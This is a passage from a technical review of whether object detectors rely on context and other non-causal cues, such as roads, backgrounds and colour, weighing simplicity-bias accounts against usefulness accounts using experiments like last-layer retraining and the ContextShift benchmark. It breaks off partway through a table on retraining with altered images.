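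Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large steps make the logits grow quickly while the network still follows the spurious feature. Its errors on counterexamples then become very confident, dominate the loss, and push the network away from the spurious feature before it has memorised the exceptions. For example, a network might always favour the class that the spurious feature points to. In a batch of 90 ordinary examples and 10 counterexamples, the counterexamples would account for 32% of the loss if that class's logit were 1 higher than the other's, and 99% if it were 5 higher. Across learning rates, test accuracy was higher when counterexamples reached a larger peak share of the loss during training. That supports the explanation, but it is a correlation, and they describe their account as far from complete.

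Puli and colleagues had instead attributed the benefit of large learning rates to keeping margins similar across groups, but results in the supplement contradict this. On Double MNIST, the network trained at a high learning rate was more robust, yet its losses were more unequal. Its average loss on ordinary examples was less than 0.001% of its loss on counterexamples, compared with about 1% at a low learning rate.

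### Features that networks learn but do not use

Qiu and colleagues' work suggested that a network that fails on counterexamples may still have learned the causal feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on photographs. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then tested them both on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

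| Training images with the usual background | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%. The first network failed on ordinary images because the background influenced its predictions more than the bird did.

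Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the last layer of a trained network and trained the new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Retraining the last layer can't add a feature that the earlier layers don't compute, so these networks must already have represented the causal features fairly well.

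The networks had all started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so training on Waterbirds may have preserved these features rather than created them. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, which place a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network given a new last layer could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched, the networks scored 0% on the worst group with their original last layers. With new last layers, they could still classify the harder picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. The networks thus completely failed to learn the causal feature only when the correlation was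 perfect and the harder picture was much harder than the digit.

Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helps mainly because the new data are better balanced across groups. Retraining on data with the same imbalance as the original training set did not help. This is consistent with the view that the causal feature is present but underweighted, since the last layer needs counterexamples to learn which feature is reliable.

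The method also has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with misleading textures. This raised the share of its decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

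### Simplicity bias as an aid to generalisation

Removing the preference for simple functions altogether would not solve the problem, because many functions fit any finite training set and most of them give arbitrary answers on new inputs. Teney and colleagues built an architecture without a preference for low frequencies. Gradient descent can train it, but with random weights its outputs look like white noise, and they call it practically useless. On this view, simplicity bias is a large part of why networks work on new data from the same domain, and shortcuts are a side effect.

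The best amount of simplicity bias depends on the task. Teney and colleagues (2025) learned new activation functions for four standard image classification datasets and found almost no improvement over ReLU. When they started from ReLU, the search ended near GELU, a widely used smooth variant. But when the same networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, the learned functions clearly improved performance, and the better networks computed more complex functions. More complex functions also helped on many of the 16 tabular datasets. The image classification tests used training and test data from the same domain, so they show that ReLU suits ordinary image classification but don't show whether it suits images with new backgrounds.

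In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) strengthened the simplicity bias of CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, by making their activation functions smoother. This made the networks more sensitive to coarse patterns relative to fine detail. After further training on CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.7% on the original test set and from 90.2% to 92.3% on a newer version of it.

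The results on iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras, were mixed. Chang and colleagues report that a stronger bias improved the average score across familiar and new data. For the smaller ResNet, however, the score rose only on familiar data, from 42.5 to 46.2, and fell slightly on new data, from 27.4 to 27.0. For the larger ResNet, both scores rose by about 3.5 points. A stronger bias also made networks more vulnerable to most attacks that change pixels slightly to cause errors. Under one standard attack, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.2% to 26.6%. None of these tests measured whether the networks relied on the background, so a gain on new data could have come from ignoring noise.

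### What remains of the third premise

Gradient descent learns the simpler feature and under-learns the rest in Shah and colleagues' data, where the features differ greatly in complexity and few or no training examples contradict the simple one. This does not hold in general, because when counterexamples exist, networks often learn the causal feature but give it too little weight. Networks can also favor a feature for reasons other than simplicity, including its size, the rarity of counterexamples, and hard examples that make the causal feature difficult to use.

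Gradient descent contributes to the preference for simple functions, but much of that preference comes from the architecture, and the loss and learning rate affect how strongly training corrects it. A weaker premise is better supported, namely that with common architectures and settings, gradient descent tends to give too much weight to non-causal features that are easy to extract and rarely wrong in the training data. This would still explain why a detector relies on the road, even if the road is not simpler than the car.

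## Whether the argument carries over from classifiers to detectors

Most experiments on simplicity bias and gradient starvation used image classifiers. A classifier can get the label "car" right by recognising the road, but a detector also has to locate the car, and it trains on many regions that contain road but no car. Both differences could make the road a less useful shortcut.

### Where non-causal features can enter

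A detector's prediction for a car can depend on the road outside the car's box, because the pooling step crops the feature map and not the image. Girshick notes that a proposal's receptive field, the part of the image that its features depend on, often spans the entire image. Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting RCNN*, put the receptive field of ResNet-101, a common backbone, at more than 1,000 pixels. For a car 50 pixels wide, nearly all of that is context. Cheng and colleagues suspect that large receptive fields cause some confident false detections, such as one on a patch of background beside a real boat.

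Context can also affect which regions reach the classification head. Ren and colleagues removed the region proposal network's scores and drew proposals at random. With 1,000 proposals per image, mAP hardly changed, going from 56.3 to 55.8, but with 100 it fell from 55.1 to 44.6. If unusual surroundings lower the scores of the anchors around a car, a detector that keeps only a few proposals may therefore discard the car before the head can classify it.

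The classification head chooses between classes, so it can use cues that don't help find objects. For example, if most trucks in the training data are white, it can use white paint to distinguish trucks from buses, even though white paint might not distinguish a vehicle from a wall.

Box regression can use context to estimate size. For example, it can estimate a car's width from the width of the lane when fog hides the car's edges. A car's position in the frame is harder for Faster R-CNN to use, because the region proposal network applies the same function at every location and predicts boxes relative to anchors. The detector could still use position if its receptive field reaches the edge of the image.

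DETR, the transformer detector of Carion and colleagues, can use context more directly, because its encoder lets every position in the feature map use information from every other. Removing the encoder's six layers lowered average precision on COCO from 40.6 to 36.7, and from 60.2 to 54.2 on large objects. Carion and colleagues think the encoder uses the whole scene to separate objects from each other. But removing it also removed about a fifth of the network's weights, so some of the drop may come from the smaller size.

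DETR has access to the whole image, but it doesn't necessarily classify objects by their background. Its decoder, which produces the predictions, mostly attended to the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. DETR also found all 24 giraffes in a synthetic image, although no training image had more than 13. It can use position more easily than Faster R-CNN can, because it predicts absolute coordinates and each of its 100 prediction slots specialises in certain areas and box sizes. Some later transformer detectors restrict attention. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes one that attends only to a few points around a reference position.

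### Empty road as a counterexample

There is good reason to doubt that a detector would learn "road means car". A classifier is trained on a street photograph as a single example that pairs road with the label "car", but for a detector the same photograph contains many pieces of road labelled "no object", and each contradicts the rule.

Ren and colleagues' settings allow a rough count. In an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, about 6,000 anchors lie fully inside the frame, and each training step samples 256 of these. At most half may be objects, and background anchors fill any remaining places. Suppose the image shows three cars on a road, 12 anchors fit a car closely enough to count as objects, and 40% of the background anchors are on the road:

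| Location of anchor | Car | Background |
|---|---|---|
| On the road | 12 | 98 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 146 |

The rule "road means car" is wrong for 98 of the 110 anchors on the road (89%). In the earlier worked example of gradient starvation, 10% counterexamples were enough to shift a model to the reliable feature.

The road is even less useful to the classification head for telling cars from background. Girshick's background proposals must partly overlap an object, so nearly all of the 64 proposals sampled from this image would be on the road. The road would then be equally common in car and background proposals.

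The box labels add to the objection. A road looks much the same for many metres, so its appearance doesn't show where one car ends and the next begins. To predict four accurate coordinates, the network has to respond to something that moves with the car, such as its outline or wheels. A detector that had learned only the road would fail on its own training images, whereas a classifier might not.

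### How context can still change a score

Cars make up 11% of the anchors on the road and none of those elsewhere. This count refutes the rule "road means car", but the road still helps predict where cars are, because "no road means no car" holds for every anchor counted. Only a car away from the road would be a counterexample to that second rule.

A detector can use this information without ever reporting a car on an empty road. Suppose its logit for "car" starts at −6, a road adds 3, a clearly visible car adds 6, and a faint car in fog adds 3. With only the classes "car" and "no object", the probabilities are:

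| Region | Logit | Probability of "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | −3 | 5% |
| Clear car on a road | 3 | 95% |
| Clear car on a lawn | 0 | 50% |
| Faint car on a road | 0 | 50% |
| Faint car on a lawn | −3 | 5% |

The empty road gets a low score, as the training labels require, but moving a clear car from the road to a lawn lowers the car's predicted probability from 95% to 50%. This can happen because the background examples only require the sum of the starting value and the road's contribution to be low, so the road's contribution doesn't have to be zero.

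A detector of this kind would miss cars in unusual places more often than falsely detect them on empty roads. This is consistent with *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), which found that changed backgrounds mainly make detectors miss objects.

Most background examples also stop contributing much to training once the detector classifies them correctly. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) considers one-stage detectors that evaluate 10,000 to 100,000 locations per image, only a few of which contain objects. It describes most locations as easy negatives that contribute "no useful learning signal", but together they can still dominate the loss. The paper's focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the detector assigns to the correct answer. If the detector assigns 95% probability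 to the correct answer for a patch of empty road, this makes the loss for that patch 400 times smaller.

DETR starts with fewer negatives. COCO images contain about seven objects on average, so about 93 of DETR's 100 slots should output "no object". Carion and colleagues give each of these slots a tenth of the normal weight in the classification loss, so together the negatives weigh about 1.3 times as much as the objects, compared with about 20 times in the street example.

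Empty background doesn't help against spurious cues that separate one class from another. A white wall labeled "no object" pushes down the logits for both "truck" and "bus", but the detector needs examples of white buses to learn that a white vehicle can be a bus. Similarly, an empty patch in the middle of the frame doesn't teach it that pedestrians can appear there, and a bare patch of desk beside a keyboard doesn't teach it that a small object beside a keyboard might be something other than a mouse.

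Box labels don't rule out these cues either, because separate outputs predict the box and the class. A detector could find a truck's edges accurately and still classify it by colour. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that a detector finds cars by the road alone, but weak against the claim that it uses context or colour to adjust the score of an object it has already found.

### Whole images and cropped animals

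*A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) proposes that detectors may be less sensitive to background because their training tells them which regions to focus on. An earlier study of wildlife cameras offers a partial test. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained classifiers on images from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest and tested them on other days at the same places and on images from nine new places. One classifier received whole images and another received only the contents of the box around each animal. The table shows how often each gave the wrong species or animal group:

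| Input | Familiar places | New places | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping halved the percentage-point increase in error at new places, but the increase relative to the error at familiar places was larger for crops (140%) than for whole images (115%). The odds of an error (wrong answers divided by right ones) rose by a factor of 3.0 for whole images and 2.7 for crops. So cropping made the animals easier to recognise everywhere but did little to reduce the proportional effect of a new place. Cropping probably helped partly because it enlarged distant animals, which shrank to a few pixels when a whole image was resized to fit the network's input, 299 pixels across.

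Cropping also doesn't remove every difference between places. Some background remains in the corners of the box, and the lighting and camera may differ, so the test can't show how much of the remaining increase came from background.

Beery and colleagues also trained a whole-image classifier with empty frames as an extra class. A clearing with no animal is a counterexample to "this clearing means coyote", much as an empty road is to "road means car". The error at new places was 41.1% with the empty frames and 41.0% without. The comparison is rough because only the first test included empty frames, but it provides no evidence that these counterexamples made the classifier rely less on the background.

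Faster R-CNN lost less accuracy at new places than the classifiers did, with mAP falling from about 77 to 71. This does not establish that detectors are less sensitive to background, because mAP and classification error are not comparable. mAP depends heavily on finding the animal, which may be easier than naming the species. The models also differed in pretraining, with the detector trained on COCO and the classifiers on ImageNet.

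### Localising first and adding context afterwards

Newer work uses one network to find the object and another to classify it. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, crop the image around candidate objects, classify the crops, and classify the whole image separately. They weight the classifier's confidence in each crop by how likely the crop is to contain an object, and keep the best crop. The final answer comes from that crop or from the whole image, whichever has the higher weighted confidence. The table shows accuracy for a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a plain crop of the centre of the image for comparison:

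| Test images | Whole image | Centre crop | Object crop | Object crop or whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

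Object crops helped most on ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, and on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Locating the object clearly mattered on ImageNet-A. But on ObjectNet and the animals with rare backgrounds, the centre crop achieved most of the gain without locating anything, so much of the benefit there may come from enlarging the object or trimming the margins.

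For the animals, cropping images to the object reduced the gap between common and rare backgrounds by about a quarter, from 15.6 points to 11.5. The remaining gap may come from background inside the crops or from differences between the two sets of photographs.

Adding context back lowered accuracy when the background was misleading. On Spawrious, a synthetic set of dog pictures in which background correlates with breed only in the training data, a network trained on whole images scored 37.9% and one trained on crops scored 94.3%. Letting the whole-image network override the crop network reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 83.0%. On photographs of fungi, whose species often grow in particular habitats, using crops instead of whole images lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%, and adding the whole image back raised it to 48.2%.

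In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues cut out each object along its outline and replace the rest of the image with grey. Accuracy reached 100% in some tests on UrbanCars, a dataset with misleading backgrounds. However, the program first has to pick the right object, which they regard as the part that remains difficult. One of their two ways of picking it uses the correct label, which is unavailable in practice.

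In both studies, a separate program locates the object and removes the context, so the classifier has no access to it, whereas the classification head of Faster R-CNN does. The results therefore show what a detector might gain from losing access to context, but not that training with boxes makes it ignore context.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing this inside a detector. They added a second classifier to Faster R-CNN that sees only the pixels in each predicted box, and multiplied the two classifiers' scores. On PASCAL VOC, mAP rose from 79.8 to 82.3, and the number of confident false detections fell by almost two-thirds. A larger backbone reached only 80.3, and a combination of two ordinary detectors reached 81.1, so size or averaging alone does not explain the gain. But the second classifier also had its own weights and trained on the detector's mistakes, so removing context may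 not account for all of the gain.

In an earlier trial, a similar crop classifier replaced Faster R-CNN's classification scores entirely, and mAP fell to 44.7. The classifier often gave an object's class to boxes that contained only a small part of the object. Cheng and colleagues attribute these errors to its ImageNet training, which rewards naming an object from any part of it. The low score is therefore poor evidence of how much a detector needs context.

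### How much context helps

Context should help most when the object itself provides little evidence, as with the car behind the hedge. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, adds that knowing where an object is likely to be reduces the area a detector has to search. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) reports that earlier studies found context improves detection in images with poor quality, noise or major occlusions.

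In *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017) reviewed 12 papers that added context to a detector and found that most methods gained less than 2 points of average precision for most classes. They then estimated the largest gain possible from knowing which other objects are in the image and where. They did this by grouping detections by confidence, splitting each group by whether a relation held, and ranking the new groups by their ratio of correct to false detections.

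For example, suppose 50 of 100 suitcase detections with similar confidence are correct. If 60 are in images with another suitcase, and 45 of those 60 are correct, ranking them first raises precision in the top 60 from 50% to 75%.

With Faster R-CNN on COCO, the best relations with other objects could add up to 5.5 points for suitcases and 4.7 for hot dogs, but only 1.6 for cats and 1.5 for zebras. On KITTI, a set of road scenes, another detector could gain at most 0.7 points for cars, 1.8 for pedestrians and 1.6 for cyclists. These estimates assume perfect knowledge of the other objects, so a real system would gain less.

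On COCO, most of the possible gain from context disappeared when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Barnea and Ben-Shahar explain this by the kinds of error that context can correct. On KITTI, the best relation could separate correct car detections from objects of the wrong class with 75% accuracy, and from background with 65%. For badly placed boxes around real cars, accuracy was only 57%, where guessing gives 50%, because a loose box around a car has the same neighbours as a tight one.

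These limits measure what extra context adds to a detector whose features may already include a lot of it, so they don't show that a detector without context would lose only 0.7 points on cars. They also cover only relations between annotated objects, not the road or the sky. Liu and colleagues' constraints on non-causal features lowered accuracy by 1.8 mAP on familiar sunny images. This is more direct evidence that such features help in familiar conditions, but the constraints also covered colour and other properties of the object.

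### Predictions that separate simplicity from usefulness

The example of cars on grass showed that context can cause failures without any simplicity bias. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that neighbouring objects in satellite images usually share a class, so context helps on average but hurts when an object's class differs from that of its neighbours.

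The simplicity account makes a stronger claim than the account that detectors use context because it is useful. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) describes a preference for simple spurious features, even over more informative features that are more complex to learn. If this holds for detectors, then when two cues are equally reliable and equally large in the image, the simpler one should influence the detector more. The context account predicts no difference.

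The two accounts also differ on large, clear objects. If a detector uses context only because it is informative, removing the context should mostly reduce accuracy on small, blurred or partly hidden objects, since a sharp image of a car leaves little doubt about what it is. If relying on the road has kept the detector from learning the car's shape properly, removing the road should reduce accuracy even on large, clear cars.

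Another test would be to train a detector on the same cars but break the link between cars and roads in the training data, then show it cars on a plain grey background. If gradient starvation is at work, this detector should recognise the cars better than one trained with the link intact. If the road merely provided additional evidence, the two detectors should do about equally well. The new backgrounds would have to be about as varied as the old ones, because greater variety could by itself improve the detector.

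The simplicity account also predicts that a detector of red and green traffic lights will rely on the colour of the light, a simple causal feature, even if the layout of the junction is a slightly better guide to the label in the training data. The usefulness account predicts that the detector will give more weight to the layout.

To test the first prediction, an experimenter could place a marker beside every truck and bus in the training images. In one version, an orange square would indicate a truck and a blue square a bus. In the other, both markers would contain the same four coloured tiles, and only their arrangement would indicate the class. In both versions, the markers would be the same size and match the class in 90% of cases. The experimenter would also need to check that a detector can learn either kind of marker when nothing else indicates the class. If swapping the markers then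 caused many more errors with the plain squares than with the tiled markers, simplicity would be the likely cause. The colour experiment in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* can't distinguish the two accounts because it varies how often colour matches the class, not how complex the cue is.

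## Experiments that change the context or the colour of objects

To test whether detectors rely on non-causal features, some researchers change how often a feature occurs with a class in the training images. Others test an already trained detector on images in which they have changed what surrounds the objects.

### White trucks

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, which introduced Cauvis, includes a small experiment on colour. The researchers cropped street images to areas with trucks and buses and left out images with many other objects. They built four training sets in which 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% of the trucks were white, and buses had the opposite bias. They tested the detectors on images with the same bias and on the original test images, which they call unbiased.

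As the share of white trucks rose from 75% to 90%, truck accuracy rose by 4.2% on the biased test and truck mAP fell by 21% on the unbiased one. The detector probably relied more on colour, since one that had simply become worse would have done worse on both tests. However, the two tests use different measures, and it is unclear from the paper whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes.

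The paper gives the share of non-white buses as 1 − p, where p is the share of white trucks, but the researchers probably meant the share of white buses. Otherwise, 90% of buses would be white whenever 90% of trucks were, and colour could not separate the classes. The paper also describes both classes as predominantly white in the original data, so the "unbiased" test probably contained many white buses that a detector could mistake for trucks. The researchers selected vehicles by colour instead of repainting them, so the white trucks may also have differed from the others in model or surroundings.

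The researchers planted this correlation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much detectors rely on colour after ordinary training. It also varied only the reliability of the colour cue, not its simplicity. If 75% of trucks and 25% of buses are white, a white vehicle is three times as likely to be a truck as a bus, assuming equal numbers of each. With 90% and 10%, it is nine times as likely. On the logit scale, the evidence from colour doubles from 1.1 to 2.2, so even a learner with no preference for simple features should rely on colour more.

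### Transplanted objects

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. A strong version of Faster R-CNN missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. The elephant also affected the detection of other objects. In some positions the detector no longer found a cup or a book, and in one it labelled a chair as a couch.

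Much of this disturbance came from the pasted object covering other things. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the detections before and after. By a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object changed the other detections at 20.6% of positions. When they counted only positions where it covered no other object, the figure was 4.5%. They saw similar errors after copying an object to another place in its own photograph, so the errors did not require an unfamiliar combination of objects.

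A single image of a partly hidden cat shows more directly how surroundings can affect a label. The detector YOLOv3 labelled the cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the bounding box didn't change this, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat corrected the label. When the researchers then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". In this image, pixels that were not part of the cat could therefore change its label, whether they were inside or outside the box.

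Saliency maps (heat maps like Grad-CAM's) also suggest that detectors use background regions. Zlotnikov and colleagues cite D-RISE, a method published in 2021 that produces such maps for detectors, as evidence of this.

### Removing the road

In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) removed the road from a detector's features instead of from the image. They trained the detector on Cityscapes, used the dataset's pixel labels to locate the road, and set the features there to zero. The share of cars the detector found fell from 76% to 65%. Removing the road hurt detection more than removing the sky, especially for small vehicles.

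This is good evidence that the detector used features from the road area. But the road is large and touches the cars, and the zeros may have disrupted later layers because they never appeared in training. A useful control would blank an equally large area of something else, equally close to the cars.

The reliance on background also varied with the training data. A detector trained on KITTI relied on vegetation instead of the road. Removing any one type of background made a detector trained on Virtual KITTI, a synthetic dataset, lose at most 3% of the cars.

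Son and colleagues attribute the link between cars and roads partly to simplicity, arguing that networks learn roads sooner than vehicles because roads are simple and constant. This argument combines the second and third premises, but they measured neither how simple roads are nor when the network learned them. They did observe that objects were often linked most strongly to the background that filled the most pixels, although Virtual KITTI was an exception. That would suggest that the size of the background matters, and size has more to do with a feature's availability than its complexity.

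Hiding random parts of the training images weakened these links and raised mAP in artificial fog from 51.2 to 53.6. A different method, which also used foggy images in training, strengthened the links with the background again. Son and colleagues suggest that fog had degraded the objects' appearance, so the detector improved by using their surroundings. If so, it was reasonable for the detector to rely more on context.

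*Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, proposes another cause of context bias, which is that pooling steps mix object and background features. Pooling can explain how information about the road reaches a car's features, but not why later layers give it so much weight.

### ContextShift

ContextShift, by Zlotnikov and colleagues, is the most detailed of these tests. They tested Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLO26M, and three transformer detectors (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). They made a dataset of 131,885 images from 4,952 COCO photographs, including about 24,000 unedited copies for comparison. In the other images, they moved, turned or resized one object, or replaced the scene with a plain synthetic background.

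They also pasted objects onto natural backgrounds from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs of 365 types of scene. They made these images during testing instead of storing them in the dataset. The main test used 1,079 photographs, each with a single object, and placed each object on 30 backgrounds that ranged from unusual to typical for its class.

To rank the backgrounds, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more or less often an object and a type of scene occur together than they would by chance:

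NPMI = log(P(object, scene) / (P(object) P(scene))) / −log P(object, scene)

The NPMI runs from −1, for pairs that never occur together, to 1, for pairs that always do, and is 0 for pairs that occur together as often as expected by chance. Suppose cars appear in 10% of all photographs and a certain type of street appears in 1%. By chance, 0.1% of photographs would show both. If half of these streets contain a car, 0.5% of photographs show both and the NPMI is 0.30. If only 1% of these streets do, 0.01% of photographs show both and the NPMI is −0.25. In the actual data, pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

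Zlotnikov and colleagues counted the objects in Places365 with another detector, YOLO-World. If YOLO-World tends to miss objects in unusual places, those pairs of object and place will look rarer than they are. When they repeated the calculation with each tested detector, the results correlated fairly well with the original results (0.68 to 0.78), but those detectors may share this weakness.

On natural backgrounds, all five detectors missed many more objects and made fewer false detections:

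| Detector | Missed objects | False detections | AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | 89% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | 78% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | 93% |

The last column gives average precision (AP) as a share of its value on the original images. Misses can rise steeply while AP falls much less. For example, a detector that goes from missing 5 objects in 100 to missing 15 has tripled its misses, but it still finds 89% as many objects as before.

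The rise in misses is better evidence of reliance on context than the fall in false detections. Zlotnikov and colleagues used only backgrounds without detectable objects, so the new images probably contained fewer things that a detector could report by mistake.

### Plain backgrounds and moved objects

The rest of the benchmark helps to separate the loss of familiar context from other changes. The table gives averages over the five detectors:

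| Change | Missed objects | AP kept |
|---|---|---|
| Solid colour as background | +13% | 95% |
| Smooth gradient as background | +20% | 91% |
| Blurry noise as background | +32% | 82% |
| Object moved within its scene | +16% | 94% |
| Object enlarged | −9% | 105% |
| Object shrunk | +106% | 81% |
| Object rotated | +94% | 57% |

(The paper's summary prints the figure for missed objects after moving as −16.4%, but its results for the individual detectors average +16.4%.)

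Zlotnikov and colleagues count turning and resizing an object as context changes because both alter its relation to the scene, but they also alter the object itself. Shrinking removes detail, and a bus turned on its side has an outline that is rare in the detector's training data. A detector that ignored context could fail on both, so these large effects are only weak evidence that the detector relies on context.

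Solid backgrounds are more informative, because they remove the whole scene and leave the object unchanged. On average the detectors missed only 13% more objects, and YOLO26M missed slightly fewer than before. If familiar backgrounds had kept these detectors from learning what objects look like, solid backgrounds should have caused far more misses. The larger losses on natural backgrounds may come partly from details in the new scene that compete with the object. But the two tests used different selections of objects, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

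Replacing the background with a solid colour or noise affected small objects more. With solid backgrounds, the share of objects for which the detector predicted a roughly correct box fell by 2.8% overall and by 9.1% for small objects. With noise, it fell by 8.4% and 22.0%. The usefulness account predicts this difference, but small objects may also suffer more from being cut out, because a larger share of their pixels lies near an edge. Zlotnikov and colleagues describe the effect of natural backgrounds as more even across sizes, which would fit the simplicity account better, but their tables don't break down that result by size.

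### Vanishing candidates

A detector can miss an object because its confidence in a correct box drops below the threshold, or because it produces no suitable box. To tell these apart, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted an object as having a candidate if any predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with it and a confidence of at least 0.01. They divided pairs of objects and natural backgrounds into five equal groups by NPMI:

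| NPMI | Objects with a candidate | Confidence in remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In every group, the share of objects with a candidate fell more than the confidence in the remaining candidates. Lowering the detection threshold recovered some missed objects, but many were still missed even at thresholds near zero. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar context mainly prevents detectors from forming candidates.

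This result is partly due to the comparison method, which measures confidence only for objects that had a candidate both before and after the change. An object whose confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.005 counts as a vanished candidate, not as a loss of confidence. This matters most for the transformer detectors, which output a fixed number of boxes, so a missing candidate means that the nearby boxes moved away or received almost no confidence. Faster R-CNN can also lose an object at the proposal stage.

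### The peak at middling compatibility

The detectors did best on backgrounds with a moderate NPMI, and worse in very unusual or very typical scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues found a similar pattern in 36,335 objects from unedited COCO photographs, whose scenes a separate network had classified. Compared with the middle fifth of objects ranked by compatibility with their scenes, the least compatible objects had 23% to 35% lower AP and 29% to 66% more misses. The most compatible had 6% to 14% lower AP and 8% to 23% more misses.

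The losses in unusual scenes are easy to explain if familiar context adds evidence for an object, as the road added 3 to the logit for "car" in the earlier example. More typical scenes should then add more evidence, and the detector should keep improving, but its performance declines in the most typical scenes.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn very specific expectations about typical scenes. A detector may therefore fail to recognise an object pasted into a familiar scene if its lighting, size or position is wrong. This is a plausible explanation for the results with pasted objects, but not for those with unedited photographs, in which the lighting and positions are real.

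The mix of objects may explain the result for these photographs. Books in a library and bottles in a bar are very typical of their scenes, but they are often small, crowded and partly hidden. Zlotnikov and colleagues didn't match the groups by class or size, so the most compatible group may contain objects that are harder to detect. The test with pasted objects controls for this better, because each object appears on many backgrounds. But its typical scenes had to contain no detectable objects, so they may not be very typical. A kitchen, for example, could have no visible cup, bowl or sink.

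The peak also depends on how one measures compatibility. When Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked scenes by how often they occurred with the object, without correcting for how common each scene was, AP rose at first and then levelled off, which fits the simple account better. In that test, three of the five detectors missed on average 2% to 15% fewer objects than in the original photographs. The losses in very unusual scenes appear with both measures, so they are more reliable than the peak.

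### Pasting artefacts

A detector may also miss a pasted object because of artifacts from the editing. Rosenfeld and colleagues noted that pasting creates abrupt edges that may never occur in the training images.

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this with five versions of their method, from plain copying and pasting to heavy blending. Depending on the version, they trimmed and softened the object's edges, matched its brightness to the new background and blurred it slightly. The size of the effect varied, but its relation to NPMI kept the same general shape. Hard edges are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. But even heavy blending doesn't correct shadows, perspective or the direction of the light.

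A better control would be to cut out each object, blend it in the same way and paste it back where it was. The test with moved objects is close to this control because it keeps the original scene, and it raised misses by only 16%. The unedited photographs have no editing artefacts and also show the losses in unusual scenes, although their objects differ as well as their scenes. Together, these results make it likely that context itself causes part of the effect.

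### Retraining on altered images

If detectors miss objects in new scenes because of their training data, adding images that break the link between object and scene should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on the 118,000 COCO training images plus about 11,000 altered ones, using a different type of change each time. They then tested it on 990 unedited photographs:

| Added training images | AP | Missed objects |
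|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | |
| Natural backgrounds | 89.9 | −18% |
| Enlarged objects | 88.8 | −9% |
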